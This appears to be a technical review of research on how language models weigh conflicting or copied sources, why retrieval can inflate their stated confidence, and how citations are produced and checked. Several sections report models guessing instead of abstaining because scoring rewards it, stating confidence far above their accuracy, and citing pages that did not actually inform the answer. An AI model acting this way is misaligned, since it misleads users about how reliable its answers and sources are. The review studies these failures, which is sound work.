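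A model can recognise the more reliable source without following it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) described two conflicting sources to models and stated how often each had been right before. They then swapped the two track records and measured how far the models' choices shifted. GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B all identified the more reliable source at least 99.5 percent of the time. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6.3 and Qwen's by zero.

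Together, these studies confirm that models often fail to act on signs of a source's reliability, but whether they fail now depends heavily on the model and on how the prompt presents the source. None of the three repeated Wan and colleagues' edits for relevance, so that part of the finding still rests on models from 2023.

Developers can also give models information about their sources' reliability. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) improved results by giving models background on each media outlet. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to judge trustworthiness on its own helped much less, raising the score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

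Many models also choose a side when nothing in the evidence favours one. Schuster and colleagues showed models two conflicting, equally plausible tables with no named source and included "Can't be answered" as an option. Eight of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10 percent.

### Counting sources

When sources disagree, how much weight the majority view deserves depends on whether the sources supporting it are independent of one another.

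Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely at the start, and each source is right 80 percent of the time. Two sources give A and one gives B. If the sources are independent, the probability of seeing these reports is:

- If A is true: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128
- If B is true: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032

The odds are four to one for A, so the right confidence in A is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032), or 80 percent. The source for B cancels out one of the sources for A, so the confidence is the same as with a single source for A.

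If the second page for A is a copy of the first, it repeats A whether or not A is true, so it adds no evidence. The probability of the reports is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if A is true and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if B is true. Confidence in A should therefore be 50 percent, even though the reader sees two pages for A and one for B.

If there is only an even chance that the second page is a copy, the right confidence is 60 percent. The error from counting copies as independent sources grows with the number of copies. Nine copies of one page against a single dissenting page still justify only 50 percent confidence, but someone who counted all nine as independent would be more than 99.99 percent sure.

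#### How common copies are

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, syndication or papers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only about 28 percent of the collection and so missed many copies.

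*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts two reports as independent only if they come from separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different interviews, measurements or datasets. Reports from two outlets are therefore not independent if both reprint a ferry company's press release, but they would be if a reporter from each outlet had interviewed the ferry's captain.

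Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, first in one report and then in three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 percent after one report, so copies could add little. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68 percent of the claims after one report, but for only 4 percent after three.

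Adding a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76 percent to zero but barely changed phi4's. Models seem to be influenced more by repeated text than by the number of sources behind it. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a table from a social media account, all 13 models favoured it over a conflicting table from a government agency. The models kept to the agency's version when the social media table appeared only once, with two accounts named as its source.

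#### Telling a model to count each source once

Some sources are only partly independent. Two guidebooks, for example, may use the same timetable but each check part of it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, as 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, as 1.27 if it is 0.6, and as one if they are copies.

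The researchers gave current models the reports with these error rates and correlations, then tested an instruction to count each source only once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. The decline almost exactly matched the loss calculated for the rule, which implies that their answers without the instruction were close to perfect. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies.

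The strongest models can evidently do the arithmetic when a prompt describes how the sources are related. Web pages seldom include this information, so a search system has to work it out. Metales and colleagues removed detected copies before the model saw the evidence. In a simulated news stream, four models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and, on average, at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. But the detector compared wording and missed all 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten. A separate check of names and other details caught most such rewrites but only 17 percent of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

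### Detecting and resolving conflicts

Several recent methods add a step between retrieval and the final answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, first look for conflicts and then choose a rule for each type:

1. The system retrieves five documents and forms all ten possible pairs. A small classifier compares the embeddings of each pair and decides whether they conflict. It sends the pairs it is unsure about, roughly a quarter, to a language model.
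2. It labels each conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion.
3. For a factual conflict, it scores each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the others, giving more weight to criteria on which the documents differ most. For a temporal conflict, it prefers the newest document. For a matter of opinion, it keeps every view.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that notes the conflict, names its sources and states its confidence.

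On three sets of questions, the full system raised the share of correct answers from 46.8–53.4 percent with ordinary RAG to 65.8–71.4 percent. A single prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to find, classify and resolve any conflicts achieved most of this gain, reaching 60.5–65.3 percent. The AI judge may have scored answers higher when they included notes about conflicts. When the researchers removed these notes, the full system's advantage over the single prompt shrank from 5.3–6.1 points to 3.1–3.7. Selecting sources partly by their agreement with other documents could also favor sources that repeat copied errors, though removing this criterion lowered the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1 percent.

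*EvidentialRAG* measures how strongly the passages conflict. A small model extracts the answer each passage supports and gives it an evidence score. The system merges different wordings of the same answer. If a passage provides evidence e for one of M possible answers and none for the others, belief in that answer is e / (e + M) and uncertainty is M / (e + M).

If the possible answers are 18:40 and 19:15, a passage with a score of 8 for 18:40 gives that time a belief of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 as uncertainty. If a second passage supports 19:15 just as strongly, the conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule, the classical way to combine such beliefs, discards this conflict and rescales the rest, leaving an uncertainty of only 0.11. *EvidentialRAG* can instead add all the conflict to the uncertainty, which rises to 0.68. The system then answers directly, explains the disagreement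 or abstains, depending on the final uncertainty.

The rule still depends on the sources being independent. If both passages support 18:40, belief rises from 0.8 to 0.96 even if one is a copy of the other, because the formula doesn't account for copying. On ambiguous questions from a public test set, the method had an estimated hallucination rate of 34.8 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for a system that checks whether retrieved passages are relevant but not whether they conflict. The method resolved 51.2 percent of conflicts, and the other system resolved 35.2 percent.

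A third approach is to train the model to write out its assessment of the evidence. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, fine-tuned four open models using 943 examples, some of which they held back for validation. Each model first labels every document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one, or irrelevant. It then names the type of conflict, using the categories of Cattan and colleagues, and either answers with citations or refuses.

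The F1 score for refusals is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few that it should not. On 736 new questions, the untuned models scored at most 0.429 and the tuned ones at least 0.826, with both long and short prompts. Training on the answers alone worked less well. However, the refusal questions for training and testing came from the same published collection, so the models may have learned some features of that collection along with the general skill.

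#### Invented conflicts

Many of these results depend on conflicts that researchers or models made up. Natural errors are hard to collect. Cattan and colleagues found a false source in only 5 of their 458 sets of search results, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages low. *ConflictRAG* describes one of its three question sets as naturally occurring, but ChatGPT wrote the opposing passages in that set, which comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o inserted the conflicts in another. Only the third has unedited questions that people found ambiguous.

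Tests with invented conflicts can still reveal real weaknesses. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired text with entries from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and used GPT-4o to falsify one of the two. On simple questions, GPT-5.1's rate of exact answers fell from 87.3 percent with consistent evidence to 51.9 percent with false text and 32.1 percent with false database entries. Most of the models tested did better when they were made to list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one.

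A method that works on invented conflicts may not work on real pages. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the debate method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents, and the adapted method at first beat systems that put everything in one prompt. But the documents followed regular templates, and a simple rule-based program with no language model extracted every answer correctly. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, the adapted method did worse than the single prompt.

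## Why retrieval makes models sound more certain

Many models abstain less often when they have retrieved text, which is reasonable if the text gives them better evidence. A model becomes more overconfident only if its certainty rises by more than its accuracy. Retrieval might cause this for several reasons, and the evidence for most of them comes from small models.

### A search seldom signals that it failed

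In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suspect that how sure a model becomes is affected by whether its tools show when they have failed. A program that contains an error often crashes and prints a message, but a search for the time of the last Sunday boat returns a list of pages whether or not any of them gives it.

They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three conditions: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it in the prompt, and with the tool after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. The tool was a search engine for trivia questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions. The table gives the results for the conditions in that order.

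| Questions and tool | Confidence on wrong answers | Accuracy on all questions, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code produces visible errors, but search returns text that often shares words with the question. The model may mistake this overlap for support and treat the search itself as verification.

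This explanation is a conjecture. The pilot used the two tools on different subjects, which could account for part of the contrast. A direct test would keep the questions fixed and vary only whether the search engine reports that it found nothing useful. The pilot's "web search" was probably an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2018, because the accuracy figures match those the paper later gives for that copy.

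Overall calibration may not have worsened, even though the model became more confident in its wrong answers. Without tools, it answered 15.5 percent of Natural Questions correctly, and its confidence in its wrong answers was 0.879. If it was about as confident in its correct answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 0.72. After search training, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the same questions was 0.528, so the gap probably shrank because accuracy rose faster than confidence. On HotpotQA, the gap barely changed, from about 0.67 by the same calculation to 0.699 after training.

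Another experiment in the paper better tests whether a model notices a failed search. The researchers gave search-trained models 1,000 factual questions, first with the old Wikipedia copy and then with live web search. With live search, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 34.8 to 76.2 percent and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which barely changed, from about 0.96 with the old copy to about 0.97 with the live web.

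The newer Qwen3-4B behaved differently. By the same calculation, its average confidence was about 0.71 with the old copy, where its accuracy was 42.2 percent, and 0.99 with the live web, where its accuracy was 85.3 percent. It was still overconfident when the search engine did badly, but it evidently responded to some sign of the failure. The conjecture may therefore describe the older 3B model better than it describes models in general.

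### Extra passages that add no information

Extra text might raise a model's confidence even if it contains nothing useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this with two open models of 8 billion parameters. Each model received a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the additional passages, which were false, on topic but missing the answer, or irrelevant. The models gave an answer and their confidence in it, from 0 to 100 percent.

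The table shows the average ECE over four sets of questions. The ranges cover three positions of the correct passage.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| With two on-topic passages | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| With two false passages | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

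False passages damaged calibration the most because the models gave more wrong answers with about the same confidence. On the two question sets for which Liu and colleagues plot average confidence, that average stayed close to its level when the models were given only the correct passage.

A model can be overconfident even when it detects a conflict between retrieved passages. Llama, for example, was asked for the home planet of Maggie's father in an episode of *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the right answer, Rigel VII, and two others gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama wrote that the passages conflicted, then chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage stated it most directly. It gave its confidence as 80 percent.

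When all the passages were false, Llama's average expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.777. Its AUROC fell to 0.416, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

Irrelevant and on-topic passages had a smaller effect on ECE, but they raised average confidence and made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. With irrelevant passages, AUROC fell by 8.6 points for Llama and 15.7 points for the DeepSeek model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sheer amount of information makes the models falsely certain.

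That conclusion rests on two small models and synthetic passages, and it conflicts with some evidence from medicine. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to its preferred option. A document containing the answer raised this probability in many models, but documents taken from unrelated questions rarely did. For Llama 2 70B, the average probability for correct answers was 0.42 without documents, 0.54 with a supporting document before the question, and 0.41 with three unrelated documents.

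Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, was an exception. It gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.51 without documents and 0.80 when three unrelated documents came before the question. Ozaki and colleagues suggest using such tests to decide which models are suitable for RAG.

The two studies measure different things. Unrelated text may affect the confidence a model states more than the probabilities behind its answers, but the studies also used different models and questions. The earlier test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, and adding distractors to a good passage barely changed the Brier score. Extra text clearly can inflate confidence, but how often it does so in practice is unknown.

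### A guess scores better than "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing teach models to guess. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out, so it will make errors on them unless it abstains. Yet most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know".

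If a scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that is right with probability p averages p points by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, so developers who select models by these scores end up favouring the ones that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and charging t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. The expected score for answering is:

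p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. Suppose a model thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40. Under ordinary grading, its expected score for answering is 0.4 points. Under the new rule, it is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3, or −1.4 points, so the model does better to abstain.

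The rule would reward good judgement about when to answer, but it doesn't require the model to tell the user how confident it is. A model with 76 percent confidence could answer without expressing any doubt and still follow the rule.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because a guess still has a better expected score than an abstention when the search finds nothing. Some research agents also have instructions not to abstain. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) told the agent to "Assume all questions can be answered" and never to reply that it had found no answer. These instructions suit a benchmark on which every question has an answer, but in a public product they would produce guesses whenever the information was missing.

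#### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

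Leading models can evidently avoid guessing at a high rate. But a low rate does not show that a model abstains at the right times, because it might also decline questions it would have answered correctly. The test is closed-book, so it does not measure whether these models guess more or less after a search.

#### Whether rewards explain the effect of search

The incentive to guess exists with or without documents, so by itself it explains why models are overconfident in general but not why search would make them more so. Search could add to the effect if it supplies a plausible wrong answer, such as a sailing time for the wrong day of the week.

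The pilot by Xuan and colleagues only partly fits this idea. Training the search model to produce right answers raised its confidence on wrong answers to Natural Questions from 0.901 to 0.948, a larger increase than the one between using no tool and prompted search. The model that ran code was also rewarded for successful answers, but its confidence on wrong answers fell. Rewarding right answers therefore does not always inflate confidence, and what the tool returns seems to matter too. Xuan and colleagues also reduced the search models' overconfidence by rewarding accurate confidence along with right answers.

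### Tone and lost hedges

Developers often tune a model's tone with preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Steyvers and Peters suspected that this training discourages hedging.

Some direct evidence supports this. Ou and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that models trained in this way are often overconfident when they state a number. One of those studies, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), traced part of the problem to reward models that gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. Like guessing, this problem affects answers written with and without documents.

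Retrieval adds another step at which doubt can be lost, because the model has to condense what it read. Suppose a ferry company writes that the last boat "is expected to leave at 18:40, weather permitting". An answer that says the boat leaves at 18:40 matches the source's time but omits both qualifications.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated the results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The study gave the models the texts directly, so it tests summarising but not search. It also covers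 only one way to lose a hedge, since a summary can turn "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients" without changing a word like "may".

Once a qualification is removed from a text, a model may struggle to restore it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many statements in its reports with the experts' confidence, from "very low" to "very high". In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose the right one for each from the four levels between "low" and "very high". Without search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent for three people without expertise in climate science.

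Nearly all the models' estimates were too high on average. On a scale from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.07 too high, but GPT-4o was 0.28 too high and Llama 3 70B was 0.44 too high. The largest overestimates were for statements labelled "low" and "medium". This is partly because any mistake about a "low" statement must be an overestimate, but that does not explain why the averages over all statements were too high. A system that summarises such a report without its labels would probably make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

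Models may also copy the tone of what they read. The false passages in Yigit-Sert's test had an encyclopedic tone, and the wrong answers models gave after reading them were mostly assertive. The test did not vary the tone while keeping the content fixed, so it cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of content.

### What *Look It Up* found

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared commercial models with and without their built-in web search. The main test has 783 questions about fixed facts, such as who held an office in a given year. The models answered each question once without search and once with up to two searches, and gave a confidence from 0 to 1.

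In experiments from August 2026, search improved accuracy, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose for all four models. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and its accuracy with search was 0.907. Kale concludes that search makes models right more often but also overconfident.

The second half of that conclusion does not follow from these figures. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so:

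ECE from overconfidence ≤ 1 − accuracy

For GPT-5 with search, overconfidence can add at most 1 − 0.907, or 0.093, to the ECE. If the ECE over all 783 questions were 0.17, at least 0.077 of it would have to come from underconfidence, meaning answers that were right more often than the model's stated confidence implied. For instance, GPT-5 might have given a confidence of 0.7 to many answers that were nearly always right.

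The 0.17 may cover only the 655 questions for which GPT-5 searched. The paper reports 131 wrong answers among these, an accuracy of 0.80. The limit would then be 0.20, and overconfidence could account for all of the 0.17. But an overall accuracy of 0.907 allows only about 73 wrong answers among all 783 questions, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right. If the ECE with search covers only the searched questions, it should be compared with the ECE without search on the same questions, because a model that searches when it is unsure will search more on the questions it finds hard.

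GPT-5 mini's figures are harder to explain. Its ECE with search was 0.27. In an earlier run of the experiment, from November 2025, its accuracy was 0.846 on all questions and about 0.74 on those for which it searched. These accuracies give limits of about 0.15 and 0.26, both below the ECE of 0.27.

Calibration may still have worsened. But expected calibration error (ECE) alone doesn't show whether the models became overconfident or underconfident, and it is unclear which questions it covers. Comparing average confidence on right and wrong answers, with and without search, would settle whether the models became overconfident.

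#### Questions about recent facts

Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training ended, such as who currently leads an organisation. In the November 2025 run, GPT-5 mini answered 68.4 percent correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 60.8 percent. Each question included a cue such as "currently", but GPT-5 mini did not search for 36 questions and Claude Haiku did not search for 26, and all the answers given without a search were wrong.

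Even when they searched, GPT-5 mini got about a fifth of the questions wrong and Claude Haiku about a third. Both did worse when they searched twice, probably because a second search usually followed a failed first one.

Later examples in the paper show where a search can go wrong:

- Asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a more recent chief executive.
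- Asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model searched for the right year but relied on a newspaper article from 1975.
- Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model opened a list that included Paris in 2024 and answered Tokyo.

The model had not found the right evidence in the first two cases, but in the third its context contained the answer. Kale measured the models' stated confidence only on the fixed facts, not on these answers.

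### Where search helps

Search appears to improve calibration in some results. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 models search the web, accuracy in restoring the IPCC labels rose from 48.7 to 89.3 percent for Pro and from 45.0 to 88.3 percent for Flash. Flash's average overestimate also fell from 0.27 to 0.10 on the same scale of 0 to 3.

But the test measures whether a model can predict the experts' confidence, not whether it knows how likely its own answers are to be right. The IPCC reports are also online, with the confidence label printed at the end of each sentence, so a search for a sentence could return its label. The paper describes no check to exclude this. The result is good evidence that search helps a model find what experts concluded, but weak evidence that it helps a model judge its own answers.

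The same study found that longer reasoning made the problem worse. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's limit on reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percent. Research agents usually reason at length between searches, so tests that compare them with a plain model may be measuring the effects of both retrieval and longer reasoning.

Forecasting is a fairer test because nobody can look up the answer. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) gave ten models 150 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, and asked for a probability at five points between each market's opening and closing. With search on, the models could see only pages from before the forecast date. They never saw the market price.

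The score compares a model's Brier score with the market's:

Brier skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A model that matches the market scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. Search raised the overall scores of all ten models by 0.14 to 0.59, but it lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time.

The effect of search depended heavily on the subject. Search helped every model on macroeconomics and sport but hurt seven of the ten on politics. GPT-5.2's score on politics fell from −0.005 without search to −0.484 with it, which means its Brier score went from about equal to the market's to almost 50 percent higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages may hold less of the information that matters in politics. The results cover only 30 political markets and have no margins of error, so a few events could account for much of any one model's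 drop.

Brier skill also combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so useful facts could improve a model's score even if the model became overconfident. The study therefore shows that search usually improved forecasts, but not whether it made them more or less overconfident.

#### Inflated confidence can still rank answers

Ou and colleagues measured the stated confidence of two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The models could run many searches before answering, and both were badly overconfident. When the better model gave a confidence of 90 to 94 percent, it was right only 53.3 percent of the time.

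Yet more confident answers were more often right. Answers with a confidence below 70 percent were almost never right, while those above 95 percent were right more than twice as often as average. DeepSeek's average accuracy was about 30 percent, so even a confidence above 95 percent left considerable doubt.

A user who takes 92 percent at face value will trust far too many answers, but a developer who has measured how often such answers are right can treat the same number as a signal to check the answer or search again. The developer has to set the cut-off using questions like those the system will face, because ranking answers by confidence can also fail, as it did when Llama read only false passages.

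## How citations are produced and when they fail

A citation lets a reader check a claim only if the cited page exists and supports the claim. How often both are true depends partly on when the system adds the citation.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A model can write citations as part of its answer. The system numbers the retrieved passages in the prompt, and the model puts a number after each sentence. It generates that number like any other token, so it may cite the wrong passage. If it writes a web address instead, the address may not exist. The citation is also not guaranteed to identify the passage the model drew on.

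In some systems, the model finishes the answer first, and a separate step looks for a page to match each sentence. If this step chooses only among pages the system has fetched, it cannot invent an address, and it can discard pages that fail a check for support. The resulting citation can't show where a claim came from, because the model wrote the sentence before this step chose a page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design.

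Adding citations afterwards works badly when the model wrote from memory. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had ChatGPT answer 1,000 ambiguous factual questions in two ways. When it received five Wikipedia passages and cited them as it wrote, the cited passages fully supported 73.6 percent of its sentences. When it answered without documents and a search then attached the closest passage to each sentence, the share was 26.7 percent. The answers written from memory contained almost as many of the expected facts, 38.3 percent compared with 40.4 percent. They were often right, but their wording differed from the passages the search had found, which made them hard to match.

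The timing of citation matters less when the model has read the documents. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used Gao and colleagues' benchmark, ALCE, to compare the two approaches on the same answers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote answers with citations, and a much smaller model then replaced the citations with its own. The share of fully supported sentences fell from 61.4 to 54.8 percent, but the share of sound citations rose from 58.1 to 65.9 percent. Answers from Mixtral, a second large model, showed the same pattern.

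In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that cite sources while generating a response with four that add citations afterward, using four collections. Two annotators from a university library judged 100 responses from each method on each collection. They found every claim properly backed in 78 percent of the responses with citations added afterward and in 69 percent of those with citations produced during generation. The methods also differed in how they searched and checked, so timing may account for only part of the gap.

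### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues defined the two standard measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence with no citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence.

The exact rule for precision has two conditions. Let C be the passages cited for a sentence s, and let φ(P, s) equal 1 if the passages P support all of s, and 0 otherwise. A citation c is precise if φ(C, s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if:

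φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

In words, the passage does not support the sentence on its own, and the other passages still support it when c is removed. Suppose the ferry chatbot gives this answer:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Do they fully support it? | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40." | Timetable, fares page | Yes, the timetable gives the time. | 1 of 2 |
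| "The crossing takes 25 minutes and costs 6 euros." | Route page, fares page | Yes, each page supports half. | 2 of 2 |
| "Bicycles travel free." | Fares page | No, the page does not mention bicycles. | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 2/3 (67 percent) and precision is 3/5 (60 percent). If the model had not cited anything for the third sentence, recall would be the same but precision would rise to 3/4 (75 percent). Researchers report both measures because a system can raise its precision by citing less.

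Neither measure reflects whether the answer is true or useful. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect scores, so Gao and colleagues also scored correctness and fluency. Some later studies, including one by Saxena and colleagues, use "recall" for a different quantity, the share of expected sources that an answer cites.

Given five passages, GPT-4 had a citation recall of 68.5 percent and a citation precision of 75.6 percent on the ambiguous questions. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, its recall was 44.0 percent and its precision 50.1 percent. Answers to the Reddit questions have to combine several web pages, so they are harder to support fully.

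### Types of failure

An answer can fail its reader in several ways, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Failure | Example for "The last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40" | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The address does not exist | A link to a page the company never published | Open the link |
| The page is off topic | The menu of the ferry café | Glance at the page |
| The page is on topic but does not support the claim | The page of Sunday fares | Read the page |
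| The page contradicts the claim | A timetable that gives 18:10 | Read the page and compare |
| The claim has no citation | No link | Search for a source |

All five lower citation recall, but a missing citation does not affect precision. Both measures count a contradiction the same as a lack of support, even though a contradiction is stronger evidence that the claim is wrong.

### Checking support automatically

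Large studies cannot have people read every cited page, so most use one of two kinds of automatic checker. One kind, the entailment model, is a language model trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second. The 11-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues used agreed with human judges on 85.1 percent of recall decisions and 77.6 percent of precision decisions. It did worse on precision partly because it could not detect partial support.

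The other kind is a general language model acting as a judge. It receives the claim and the cited page in its prompt and returns a verdict. It can also sort failures into types, such as a fabricated claim or a missing citation.

Both kinds can favour some styles of writing. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five leading checkers on 11 datasets. The checkers were inconsistent with one another and often misjudged a system's overall accuracy. They were also biased against text that was heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of a document. A system that combines evidence in its own words may therefore score worse than one that copies sentences.

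A checker that is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims can still make a good system look much worse than it is. Suppose the cited pages support 90 of 100 claims, and the checker is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds. On average, it passes 76.5 supported claims and 1.5 unsupported ones, so the measured support rate is 78 percent instead of 90. It flags the other 22 claims, but only 8.5 of those are unsupported. If the pages supported only half the claims, the errors would cancel out and the measured rate would be right.

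### When the cited page was not the source

A cited page can support a claim that the model did not take from it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer Berlin from parametric knowledge, then cite a retrieved page that also gives Berlin. The output is identical to what it would be if the model had found the answer on the page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document supports the statement and causally affected it.

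A citation can confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany even if the model didn't get the answer from the cited source. Such a citation misleads readers who take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model that learned in training that a ferry leaves at 18:40 may cite a timetable that happens to agree, then still give 18:40 after the timetable changes.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions that people had typed into a search engine, using five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. Then they asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the phrase.

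| Document that received the phrase | Question-answer pairs built | Cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12 percent |
| Relevant document the model had not cited | 702 | 57 percent |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55 percent |

The new answer repeated the old phrase in only 63 to 70 percent of cases, and the 12 percent figure (116 of 936) is based on those cases alone. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is probably common, but the test had no control run without the added phrase.

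Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 500 questions from each of four collections. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The passage about Ledger was still in the context, but the model gave the same answer and cited the plot summary instead.

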